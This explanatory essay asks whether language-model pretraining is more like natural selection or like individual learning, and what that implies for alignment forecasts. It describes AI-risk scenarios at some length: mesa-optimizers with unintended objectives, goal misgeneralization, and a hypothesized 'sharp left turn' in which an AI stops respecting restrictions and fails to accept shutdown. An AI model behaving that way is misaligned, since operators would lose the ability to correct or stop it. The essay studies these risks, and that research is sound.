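# Is pretraining more like evolution or like individual learning, and does the answer change alignment forecasts?

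## What is being compared, and why does it matter for alignment?

Large language models are computer programs that read and write text. They get almost all of their abilities from a long automatic training process rather than from rules that programmers wrote. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model that starts with random numbers inside it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. The finished system can write software or discuss ethics, but nobody designed the internal machinery that does this, and researchers can explain only parts of it.

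People who want to forecast how such systems will behave have therefore looked for a precedent. The human mind is the obvious candidate, since it also came out of processes that nobody planned. Natural selection shaped the human brain over a vast number of generations, and each person then spends a lifetime learning. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, disagree about whether pretraining is more like evolution or individual learning. This matters because evolution and upbringing have very different records of producing minds with a particular goal.

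### Making a language model

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and a large model has billions or trillions of them. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish.

Developers collect text and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes an error, called the loss, which is usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is Paris". The loss on "Paris" is 1.61 if the model gave it a probability of 0.2, and 0.11 if the model gave it 0.9.

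Gradient descent is the procedure that changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error on the current examples. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe, describe the step in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. For each batch of text, the program calculates how much better or worse the predictions would have been if each weight had been a little different. It then applies the same rule to all of them:

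new weight = old weight − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and η is a small step size. A single step barely changes the model, so the program repeats it over trillions of tokens. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model", which can continue almost any text plausibly but does not yet behave like an assistant.

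Post-training covers the later stages of training, which shape the pretrained model's behaviour and skills. Developers often begin by training the model on more examples, using a smaller set chosen for quality or subject. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a rule called the reward function scores them, and further weight changes make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may be based on human judgements of which answers are better, or on a program that checks a mathematical result or runs the code. The word "reward" can mislead, since the model does not receive anything and the score only determines which way the weights move.

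When the public uses the model, its weights ordinarily stay fixed, but it can still adapt. If a user defines an invented word in the prompt, the model will use the word correctly for the rest of the conversation. Adapting to examples or information in the prompt while the weights stay fixed is called in-context learning. The term comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), which introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3. The paper compared the model's results when the prompt included worked examples of a task, typically between 10 and 100, with its results when given only an instruction. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the examples raised the score from 81.5 to 85.0 out of 100. Across the paper's benchmarks as a whole, larger models gained more from the examples than smaller ones did.

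A language model therefore learns in two ways. In-weight learning is what gradient descent stores in the weights, and in-context learning happens on top of it, within a single prompt. Researchers call the slow process that shapes a learner the outer loop, and the faster learning that the learner then does the inner loop. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of research on language and neural networks, points out that the inner loop can have a learning rate and built-in expectations that the outer loop lacks. Much of the dispute about evolution is over whether this resemblance in structure is enough to support a forecast.

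### Making a human mind

Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that offspring inherit some of the differences, and that the differences affect how many offspring survive. It changes how common each gene variant is. If a tenth of a population carries a variant, and carriers leave 5 percent more descendants than everyone else, the variant's share in the next generation is 0.105 / 1.005, or about 10.4 percent, ignoring the complications of sexual inheritance. After a hundred generations it is about 94 percent. The share grows because carriers leave more descendants, without any individual's genes changing.

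To a first approximation, natural selection tends to raise inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's success at passing on its genes, counting copies carried by relatives. A worker bee that never breeds can still have high inclusive fitness because she helps raise sisters who share her genes.

Selection acts on brains only through the genome, and the genome is small. Yudkowsky and Soares put it at 3 billion DNA bases, or roughly 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. That is far too little to list the connections in a human brain. The genome can, however, direct the growth of a brain with a rough layout, a capacity to learn and a set of innate drives such as hunger and pain. These drives are an animal's reward function, and they work even if the animal doesn't understand what they are for. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* (2025), another page from the book's website, Yudkowsky and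 Soares give the example of a squirrel, which hoards nuts out of an inborn compulsion and may have no idea that winter is coming. Humans likewise enjoy sweet food without first considering how many calories it contains.

Individual learning is what one person or animal learns between birth and death. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety and neuroscience, outlines how it works in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) In his account, one part of the brain runs a learning algorithm that builds a predictive model of the world and chooses actions that tend to bring high reward. Another part calculates the reward. This is a theory, and neuroscientists would dispute some of it, but the part that matters here is the division between a learner and an innate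 source of reward.

None of this learning enters the genome. Most of it disappears when the person dies, and only what they passed to others through speech, writing and example survives.

### Two analogies and three forecasts

In the evolution analogy, training corresponds to natural selection, with gradient descent as the slow outer loop that keeps whatever happens to work. The trained model, as it reads its prompt and acts on it, corresponds to an organism.

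In the learning analogy, training corresponds to one lifetime, and gradient descent changes the weights as experience changes a brain. The code and reward function correspond to the genome, so the human engineers who write them correspond to evolution.

People who compare pretraining to evolution look at different evidence about how goals form than people who compare it to individual learning. The evolution comparison raises the question of how closely human desires match inclusive genetic fitness, and contraception is an obvious mismatch. Someone who favors the learning comparison will look instead at how children with ordinary innate drives come to hold particular values, and how much the adults around them can influence those values. At least three forecasts about AI depend partly on which evidence a person trusts.

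In goal misgeneralization, a trained system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal its trainers did not intend. The trigger is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it later meets. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give a toy case in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Developers reward an AI for reaching the door in a series of mazes, and every door in training happens to be red. Later the AI enters mazes with blue doors and with red objects that are not doors. It may go to the door, or it may navigate just as skilfully to something red. Developers cannot tell which from its training record, because both goals would have earned the same reward.

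The sharp left turn is the larger claim that at some point an AI's abilities will spread quickly to many new domains but its good behaviour will not. Soares named it in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). For example, a system might master physics, bioengineering and psychology in a short time, without specific training in most of the skills involved, and in the same period stop respecting restrictions it had always respected. As a precedent, Soares points out that humans reached the Moon although natural selection had never favoured good rocket engineers.

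The third forecast concerns the transfer of trained values, or whether behaviour that developers deliberately teach will hold in situations unlike those in training. Soares describes a fictional company that trains an AI, inside video games, to let certain characters remove it from play, as practice for accepting shutdown by real operators. Soares expects this training to fail once the system takes its sharp left turn. But the same question arises for models that never make such a leap, so researchers can test it on existing systems.

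### A short history of the argument

The comparison with evolution is older than modern language models. Before 2019, people who worried about AI training sometimes spoke of "optimization daemons", a phrase that grew out of discussions about humans and natural selection. Hubinger and colleagues wanted a less anthropomorphic term. They defined an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective the system itself represents. Gradient descent fits the definition because it searches through possible weights, and they called it the base optimizer. The network it produces may also be an optimizer, for instance if the network compares plans before acting. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they took as the opposite of "meta".

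The worry is that the two may have different objectives. Programmers specify the first objective, but the second is whatever gradient descent found that performed well during training. Hubinger and colleagues illustrated this with evolution. Selection for inclusive genetic fitness produced human brains, which plan and pursue goals, but few people explicitly value how common their genes become. In a footnote, they call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but warn that it would not survive intense scrutiny. Later writers on both sides have relied on it much more heavily.

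Byrnes objected in 2021 that engineers do not usually work the way evolution does. People invented every well-known learning algorithm directly, and Byrnes expected them to invent AGI's learning algorithm directly too, so that training would correspond to a lifetime. Byrnes was predicting future systems more than describing GPT-3, which Byrnes thought learned quite differently from a person. Byrnes expected controlling an AI's goals to be hard under both analogies, and did not know which would prove safer.

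Yudkowsky gave the evolutionary argument its most forceful form in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in June 2022. The list's central claim is that "capabilities generalize further than alignment" once capabilities begin to generalize far. Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that gradient descent differs from natural selection in important ways. He replied that human evolution is the only observed case in which an outer optimization process produced a general intelligence, so dismissing it discards the one relevant data point. Soares, who also worked at MIRI, relied on the same precedent in his essay on the sharp left turn that year.

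Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, disputed that precedent in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), arguing that the human leap had causes peculiar to evolution that AI training does not share. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed at length and Pope replied, in an exchange available under *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. By the time Byrnes reviewed the debate in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), each side had written many essays. Byrnes still thought evolution was a poor analogy for AGI and offered a different one, but he was mostly pessimistic even so, which shows that rejecting the evolution analogy does not commit anyone to optimism about AI.

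The argument reached a general readership in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose fourth chapter centres on natural selection. On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that today's AI developers play the role of natural selection, since they push a system towards the behaviour they want without knowing what structures produce it. The website also has a long account of how gradient descent and natural selection differ, and a warning against loose biological comparisons. The argument's best-known defenders therefore make a narrower claim than the slogan suggests, which is that both processes blindly adjust something internal until the outward behaviour is right. Critics have kept looking for a closer analogy. One response to the book, *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, uses the breeding of domestic animals instead of natural selection in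 the wild.

In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, placed pretraining somewhere between human evolution and human learning. A language model starts from random weights and needs trillions of tokens, whereas a baby is born with a brain that evolution has already partly organised. On this view, pretraining has to supply some of what people inherit as well as much of what they learn. Amodei also placed in-context learning between the learning a person does over years and the learning a person does on the spot.

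## Which stage of AI training corresponds to which stage in the making of a human mind?

Evolution shapes a human mind first, followed by years of learning and then by whatever the person works out in the moment. A language model goes through pretraining and post-training, then adapts to its prompt. People who have tried to match these stages disagree about which ones correspond.

Most of the proposals come from writers already introduced. Another comes from Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, who explained his view to Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025).

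| Mapping | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | In-context learning | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training as evolution | Natural selection | More natural selection | One lifetime | Yudkowsky and Soares for training; Patel adds the lifetime |
| Genome as code | Lifetime learning | Lifetime learning | An adult's thinking | Byrnes; Pope takes a similar view |
| Substitute for evolution | A crude replacement for evolution | Learning from that starting point | Working memory | Karpathy |
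| Stages in between | Between evolution and human learning | Between evolution and human learning | Between long-term and short-term learning | Amodei |
| Selective breeding | Breeding in a chosen environment | Breeding for a chosen trait | No stated counterpart | A 2026 response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |

### Training as evolution, a prompt as a lifetime

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection. Patel suggested to Karpathy that in-context learning, in which a model learns from its prompt, is like learning within a human lifetime. Gradient descent gives the model this ability, much as evolution gave people the capacity to learn, but in both cases Patel thought the resulting learning was a different process from the one that produced it. Karpathy doubted that in-context learning is so different from gradient descent, since some experiments suggest that it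 runs something like a small gradient descent inside the network.

Each pretraining document is structurally a little like one lifetime in a series. The model builds up temporary internal state as it reads the document and loses that state when the document ends. Only the change to the weights carries over to later documents.

The problem with comparing pretraining to evolution is that pretrained weights hold a great deal of knowledge about subjects like French geography and tax law, which no baby is born knowing. Patel raised this objection himself, saying that evolution supplies an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge too. A defender of the comparison can reply that models learn by prediction during the stage that corresponds to ancestral history, whereas organisms do so during their lifetimes. But then a model at the start of a prompt resembles an educated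 adult more than a newborn, and the prompt seems more like a day of that adult's work than a lifetime.

### The genome as source code

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes illustrates his version of the learning analogy with a program that learns to play Pac-Man. The trained program corresponds to the way an adult thinks and acts, and engineers design the learner, as evolution did for humans.

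Developers today do not evolve millions of learning algorithms, which supports this part of the account. Pope points out that OpenAI tuned GPT-4's training process on small models and could predict some of the final model's performance from runs that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation.

Byrnes also listed three ingredients that a project must have for the evolution analogy to be right, and today's models are worth checking against each.

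"Outer + Inner" means that people write and run an outer algorithm, which automatically searches for an inner one. In every language model, gradient descent is the outer algorithm and the trained network is the inner one. This does little to settle whether pretraining is more like evolution or individual learning, because Byrnes also describes a human lifetime in these terms, with an innate learning algorithm that edits a person's knowledge and habits.

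"Outer As Lead Designer" means that the search does most of the design and produces a result that puzzles people. A search that only adjusts a few settings, such as the number of layers, does not count. Today's models fit this definition only partly. People designed the network's layout and the rule for changing its weights, but not the methods the trained network uses to translate a sentence or pick up a new word from its prompt.

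Byrnes conceded that GPT-3's trained network was a learning algorithm of sorts, and that an automated search had found it. He set it aside because he doubted it was the right sort for AGI. He also expected people to go on inventing learning algorithms themselves, because automated search works best for programs that are complicated but quick to run, such as an image classifier, which a computer can test thousands of times a second. Learning algorithms usually rest on a few simple principles and can take weeks to run on a supercomputer. This argument doesn't apply to in-context learning, because each episode takes only a single pass through a document.

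"Inner As AGI" means that the trained system can do its work without the outer algorithm running. A person, for example, can answer a hard question without any further evolution. Language models meet this condition because they do a lot of work with fixed weights, which is how companies ordinarily deploy them. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that AI was already writing 90 percent of the lines of code at Anthropic.

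Byrnes doubted that a fixed network could keep enlarging its understanding. His example was a learner who meets two ideas that seem to conflict: demand curves usually slope down, yet many studies find that minimum wages do not cause unemployment. A person works out a subtler view and builds on it, using the same process at school and at work. A language model would need gradient descent to do this during training and a completely different mechanism to do it afterwards, so its developers would have to solve the core problem of AGI twice.

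The evolution analogy also had a problem with incentives. Suppose training rewards a model for answering questions about a biology textbook placed in its prompt. The model can succeed by learning from the book or by already knowing the biology, and the more it knows, the less it gains from being a good learner. This problem doesn't arise in evolution, because the genome is too small to store that knowledge. Byrnes knew of no animal that starts life with a broad web of knowledge and then extends it unaided, and he thought AI developers would prefer to keep the outer algorithm running during use. But he allowed that the evolution analogy might be acceptable if someone built a system that worked this way.

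Ordinary text contains part of the missing incentive. A new novel has characters who exist nowhere else, so a model cannot predict the later chapters from memory and has to use the earlier ones. By 2026 Amodei was describing models as "very good at learning and adapting" within contexts of a million tokens. Byrnes had thought that GPT-3 could not expand its knowledge without limit, partly because its context was finite. That obstacle is now smaller, but the context still ends, and whatever the model worked out in it is lost unless someone saves it.

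So current models fit the evolution analogy better than Byrnes expected in 2021, and they fit his own mapping imperfectly. He compared a human mind without its learning algorithm to an amnesiac, and a deployed language model is roughly like that from one conversation to the next.

### Pretraining as a stand-in for evolution

Karpathy is wary of comparing models with animals at all. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, which it cannot have learned by trial and error, so evolution must have built the ability in. AI developers have no practical way to run evolution, so they train networks to imitate internet text, which also produces something with a lot built in. Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution" because it is the version that current technology allows, and it provides a starting point from which reinforcement learning can work.

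Karpathy's work at OpenAI on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse offers some evidence for this. Agents like that began with no useful knowledge, pressed keys more or less at random, and earned rewards too rarely to learn from them. Developers now build computer-using agents on top of language models, and Karpathy thinks the earlier attempts failed because they skipped pretraining. Pretraining makes these agents' later learning possible, roughly as evolution does for the zebra.

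Patel objected that evolution does not hand down knowledge. Karpathy agreed that this was a fair point and said that during pretraining the network both picks up facts and develops general procedures, including those behind in-context learning. He would like to keep the procedures and remove much of the knowledge, which he suspects makes models rely too much on what they remember.

Evolution is a much better analogy for the procedures than for the facts. Karpathy himself compares the facts to personal memory. He likens what a model keeps in its weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and what is in the prompt to working memory. A model asked about a book from memory will often be only roughly right, and will do much better with the chapter in its prompt. Karpathy thinks people use reinforcement learning mainly for physical skills such as throwing and hardly at all for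 solving problems, so in his scheme that stage of training has no close human counterpart.

Amodei keeps the idea of a hybrid but describes it as a range from evolution, through long-term and short-term learning, to immediate reaction. He treats reinforcement learning and pretraining alike because he has seen the same pattern in both. GPT-1 trained on a narrow body of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the web, and models then began to do things such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices, in effect fitting a line to numbers they had never seen. As developers move from mathematics contests to a wider range of tasks, he expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way.

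Patel was not fully satisfied. He asked why companies pay for special practice environments that teach a model to use Slack if an inefficient, evolution-like stage already produces a model that learns quickly from its prompt. Amodei answered that the practice is meant to build general ability and that nobody is trying to cover every skill. He may well be right, but a mapping that puts every stage "between" two others fits almost any result about how fast models learn, and Amodei offered this one as a guess at a puzzle he had not solved.

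### Selective breeding

Training a model differs from both natural selection and a human upbringing, because developers choose the situations the model encounters and also write the rule that scores its behaviour. No one directs natural selection. Parents and teachers control some of a child's experiences, but they cannot rewrite the innate drives that make some of those experiences rewarding. If a child enjoys humiliating others, adults can punish or distract the child, but the enjoyment may remain.

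This mapping is attractive mainly because animal breeders have both kinds of control, as when people decided where early dogs lived and which ones had puppies. The resulting dogs suit life with humans, and if we judged them by how well they would reproduce in the wild, we would miss what the breeders selected for. Breeders can also favour traits that would be useless or harmful without human protection, as they did with toy breeds.

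Selective breeding resembles post-training more than pretraining. A breeder who wants a calm dog selects for calmness, but developers who pretrain a model select for accurate text prediction, which few of them want for its own sake. They use it because text is plentiful and the next token automatically provides a correct answer. Only in post-training do they reward something close to the behaviour they want, and even then they control the score, not what the network learns to achieve it.

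Breeding is also much less precise, because a breeder has to wait for useful variations to appear and can change a dog's brain only through its genes. It would be very hard to breed a dog with an innate concept of human welfare. A language model learns some version of that concept from text, though it may not act on it.

### What each process changes, and what it keeps

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues that evolution works on two levels and AI training on one. Natural selection shapes an animal's thinking only through genes and the learning they set up, while gradient descent adjusts the network that does the thinking.

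Pope describes evolution as working on two levels, with learning inside each lifetime and natural selection across generations. If a brain makes two learning updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion of them. Death then erases nearly all of that learning, and natural selection makes one small change to the mix of genes. Pope says no sensible developer would copy this arrangement. Researchers have tried milder two-level schemes, including one Pope cites that spent 10 to 40 times more computation on its inner loop. A later study got about the same performance after removing nearly all of that inner computation.

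In-context learning complicates the claim that training has one level. As a model reads a document in pretraining, it adapts to what it has read so far, and that adaptation disappears before the next document. Evolution has a similar inner loop, because what an animal learns within its lifetime is lost when it dies. But the model's inner loop covers thousands of tokens, while a brain makes a billion updates. More importantly, gradient descent can write the document's content into the weights. After a model reads a page of history, the next update makes it slightly better at predicting the dates on that page, whereas a historian's children do not inherit the dates she knew.

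How much this difference matters depends on how much evolution builds in. In a reply to CuriousApe11's question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Byrnes said that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, including the brain's layout and its reward function. He contrasted this with a school of thought in which lifetime learning matters less, naming the psychologist Steven Pinker and the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby as examples. He suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares were closer to that school. If they are, their analogy is less odd than Pope makes it look, because that school holds that natural selection shaped much of human thinking fairly directly, through genes that specify it.

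### How much one step can accomplish

If mutations are small and equally likely in every direction, and natural selection keeps the ones that raise fitness, then the average change follows the same slope that gradient descent would. But gradient descent has no competing population, and it calculates the slope for every weight, whereas selection follows it only by trial and error.

In a 1999 paper, the physicist David MacKay calculated how much trial and error can achieve. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) describes and criticizes that work. In MacKay's model, a genome is a row of *G* positions, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Every generation the population doubles, then the less fit half dies before reproducing. If new variation comes only from mutation, the population gains at most about one bit per generation. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question,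 and keeping the better half of a population amounts to roughly one such answer.

Recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes in each child, makes selection far more productive. In a population that starts at random, the average genome has *G*/2 good positions, with a standard deviation of √*G*/2. On a bell curve, the average of the upper half lies about 0.8 standard deviations above the average of the whole, so

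gain per generation ≈ 0.8 × √*G*/2 = 0.4√*G*

Mating then reshuffles the survivors' genes and restores most of the spread, so the next round of selection can produce a similar gain. For a genome of 100 million bits, the figure Worden uses for humans, the gain is about 4,000 good positions per generation.

Now suppose the correct direction of change were known separately for each position. One update could then correct all the bad positions, a gain of *G*/2, or 50 million. Selection with recombination gains about 1/12,500 as much. Real gradient descent needs more than one step, because the slope it calculates is accurate only for small changes and the weights interact. But a single batch of text still gives it a separate direction for every weight, which is the advantage the toy model isolates.

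Worden thinks MacKay's figure is far too high for any living thing, because fitness behaves more like a product than a sum. For example, cells get energy through a chain of chemical reactions, each of which needs its own working enzyme, and if one enzyme fails, good versions of the others don't make up for it. Worden also counts a different kind of information, the kind that shows up in an animal's body or behaviour. A population that goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to entirely blue-eyed gains one bit. He calculates that a species with *n* offspring per couple can gain at most about log₂(*n*/2) bits per generation in the long run, which is one bit for four offspring. At that rate, two million years of human evolution, at 25 years a generation, would have added at most 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes.

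A more general result by Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, makes one bit look less like a universal limit. They measure information by how far selection pushes a population away from what chance alone would produce, and they prove that

gain per generation ≤ *k* × *N* × *C*

where *N* is the population size, *C* measures how much fitness varies within the population, and *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. The ceiling rises with population size. They also find that selection accumulates information most efficiently when it acts weakly on each of many genes, a common pattern in the genetics of complex traits. That is closer to MacKay's assumption than Worden allows, although his objection still has force for a new organ whose parts must all work together. And since the formula gives only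 a ceiling, the true rate could be much lower.

Patel roughly estimated that the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3, which trained on about 15 trillion tokens, has 0.07 bits of storage in its weights for each token. If one update used a million tokens, that would be about 70,000 bits. This is storage capacity rather than useful knowledge, and it is not the same quantity that MacKay or Worden counted. Even so, on Worden's figure, human evolution would have needed nearly two million years to gain 70,000 bits.

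### Which properties favour which mapping

How gradient descent works supports the analogy with individual learning. It changes the circuits the model thinks with, it retains the content of what the model has read, and each step uses detailed information about every weight. These properties matter most for predicting what a model will know and whether training can directly shape a particular habit of thought.

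Evolution is a better match than individual learning for the conditions under which gradient descent operates. Pretraining starts from random weights and produces in-context learning, a second kind of learning that nobody designed and that happens while the weights are fixed. Anyone worried about what a model might work out for itself after training therefore has reason to consider the comparison with evolution. Karpathy's and Amodei's mappings are useful here because pretraining can supply both inherited structure and acquired knowledge in them, but they are less helpful for deciding which of the two should guide a forecast.

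Developers control the rewards in training, which favours the analogy with selective breeding, especially for post-training. No one can redefine success for wild animals or children and run the process again. Despite their different labels, all the mappings agree that the trained network's internal workings come from an automatic process rather than a blueprint.

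## Does the amount of data and computation make pretraining look like evolution?

Language models are trained on far more text than any person reads, and Amodei takes this as a sign that pretraining supplies some of what evolution gives people. On this reasoning, a child can learn to talk from a modest amount of speech only because so much is in place at birth, and a model needs the extra text because it starts without this. The difference in the amount of data would then show how much of pretraining corresponds to evolution.

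A 12-year-old has heard roughly 100 million words. That round figure appears in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong whose author thinks the gap has mostly ordinary causes. Against Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, that gives a ratio of

15,000,000,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 150,000

How many words a child hears is uncertain. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, puts the upper limit at about a million a month, or 60 million by the age of five. Children in homes with little talk may hear a tenth of that. A 20-year-old who reads two or three books a week could have taken in 400 million words. Even so, Llama 3's training data is 37,500 times as large as that reader's total, and 2.5 million times as large as that of a five-year-old in a quiet home.

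### What the ratio leaves out

Tokens are not words, but this hardly matters. Four tokens make about three English words, which brings 150,000 down to roughly 110,000.

Children also see, touch and move, and this could matter a great deal. Frank lists rich sensory experience as one of three possible reasons why children need so little language, along with innate knowledge and the fact that adults talk *with* children, often in simplified speech. The LessWrong post tries to measure the visual part. It takes a million nerve fibres from each eye, 10 bits a second per fibre (a rate based on measurements in guinea pigs), a factor of 1.2 because the two eyes see nearly the same scene, and 200 million waking seconds by the age of 12:

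10⁶ × 10 × 1.2 × 2 × 10⁸ = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion tokens, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits at 4 bits per token. Measured in bits, the child has received 15 times more data than the model.

That reversal is less impressive than it looks. In the comments under the post, Byrnes points out that blind people, including those who are also deaf, are about as intelligent as everyone else when they were born without sight, although he thinks more than 99 percent of the data reaching the brain is visual. Patel makes the same argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) and adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less language than hearing people. So sight can't be the main reason that 100 million words are enough. Touch and movement could still matter, since a deafblind child has both.

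There is also no agreed way to convert visual input into tokens. Patel guesses that all of a person's senses supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. At 4 bits per token, the post's figure for the eyes alone would be 600 trillion tokens.

The ratio also doesn't account for differences in what the two learners have learned. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens can write programs in dozens of languages and answer questions about medieval trade or organic chemistry. No 12-year-old can do all this, and much of the training text went into teaching the model these things. A fairer comparison would measure how much text a model needs to reach a child's level. Even that is awkward because researchers, as Frank notes, tend to give models complex reasoning problems and give children simple tasks with plenty of help. But he expects a gap to remain under matched tests, since adults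 pass most of the tests that models take after seeing only a tiny fraction of the text.

### Training models on a child's share of words

The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition, comes close to the fairer comparison. Entrants train the best model they can on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. They can use the organisers' corpus, which includes 29 million words of speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles and an encyclopedia in simple English. The third round drew 32 models and introduced a cap of about ten passes over the text (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) explains that the cap was added because models trained with more passes had been winning, and because no child hears every sentence hundreds of times.

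The organisers gave one prize for language tasks in each of these divisions:

| Division | Winning method | Winner's score | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million words | A diffusion model, which learns to restore hidden words | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| 10 million words | Filling in hidden words, with extra practice on the hardest | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| 100 million words plus a teacher | Writing stories that a Llama model scores | 54.4 | 54.1 |

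The baselines in the first two rows are versions of GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, which learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. Ten times as much text raised its score by less than six points. No entrant beat it at 100 million words. Many entrants trained their models on easy text before hard text, as one might teach a child, but changes to the network or the training task worked better.

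Models can learn grammar without trillions of words. One of the tests, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and a model passes an item by giving the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Some entries did about as well on it as a Llama model with 70 billion weights trained on trillions of tokens. These small networks started from random weights, so a learner can get a good deal of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears, without whatever evolution contributes to a child's grasp of grammar. However, the networks read those words up to ten times, and people had spent years refining their design.

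They were much weaker elsewhere. On a test of basic world knowledge, most scored within a few points of the 50 percent expected from guessing. They scored below people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and in a separate study models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation. They also could not reliably learn from examples in the prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the necessary circuits form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and Gul and colleagues still list this kind of learning as an open problem. That threshold is 25 to 50 times a child's input, a large gap but far smaller than a factor of 150,000.

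Entrants in the competition have also tested two of Frank's explanations, with little success so far. They could train on captioned pictures or have a larger model comment on what their own model wrote. Gul and colleagues report that no entry trained on pictures beat the organisers' baselines, and no entry that used a larger model's feedback outperformed the ordinary text-only entries. This is weak evidence against Frank, though, because a score from a Llama model is a poor substitute for a parent, and the picture entries had to use preprocessed image data.

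Most of the BabyLM corpus isn't speech that a child heard. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) instead used transcripts of video recorded from the child's point of view in 20 English-speaking families, with children aged 6 months to 3 years. They trained a separate model on each family's transcripts, which ranged from about 1,000 to 725,000 tokens, and another on all 2.8 million tokens together. They repeated this with two kinds of network in two sizes, five times each.

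Grammar improved with data here too. On a test like BLiMP but with simpler vocabulary, the larger GPT-2 network averaged 55 percent when trained on data from one family and 67 percent when trained on data from all of them. World knowledge scores stayed at about 50 percent, which is chance, in every condition. When the researchers switched to up to 200 million words of artificial conversations written by GPT-4, scores rose steadily on all the tests, including world knowledge. The researchers suggest that talk at home may not contain enough about the wider world.

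Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families also differed by several points, so the number of words doesn't fully capture the quality of the speech. But the study is a harsh test because the models had less to learn from than a child does. By Frank's estimates, even a child in a quiet home hears about 3.6 million words by the age of three, more than all 20 families' transcripts combined, and the child can see what people are talking about.

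### Larger models and repeated text

The LessWrong post offers two further explanations for the gap that don't involve evolution. Larger networks need less data to reach the same performance, and the human brain has about 150 trillion synapses, perhaps 15 times the rumoured number of weights in Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Developers also rarely try to make models learn as much as possible from each page, because collecting more pages has been cheaper.

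Patel answers the point about size with a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted to their training runs in 2022:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of tokens, and *E* is the error that no model can remove. Adding weights shrinks only the middle term. If developers split a fixed budget of computation between weights and tokens in the best way, the middle term comes out at β/α times the last one. An infinitely large model would have no middle term at all, so its last term could grow by a factor of 1 + β/α without making the loss any worse. With the fitted values α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the saving in data is

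(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = (1 + 0.28/0.34)^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to 10. Dividing 150,000 by 8.5 still leaves about 17,600, so size alone cannot close the gap if the formula holds when extrapolated that far. However, the formula describes one standard way of training, and other methods use data more efficiently.

The simplest alternative is to train on the same text again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work which found that up to four passes are nearly as good as fresh text, after which the benefit falls quickly. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes how, with still more repetition, a model starts to memorise its text and gets worse at predicting new text. Diffusion models are less prone to this, which may partly explain why one did well in BabyLM.

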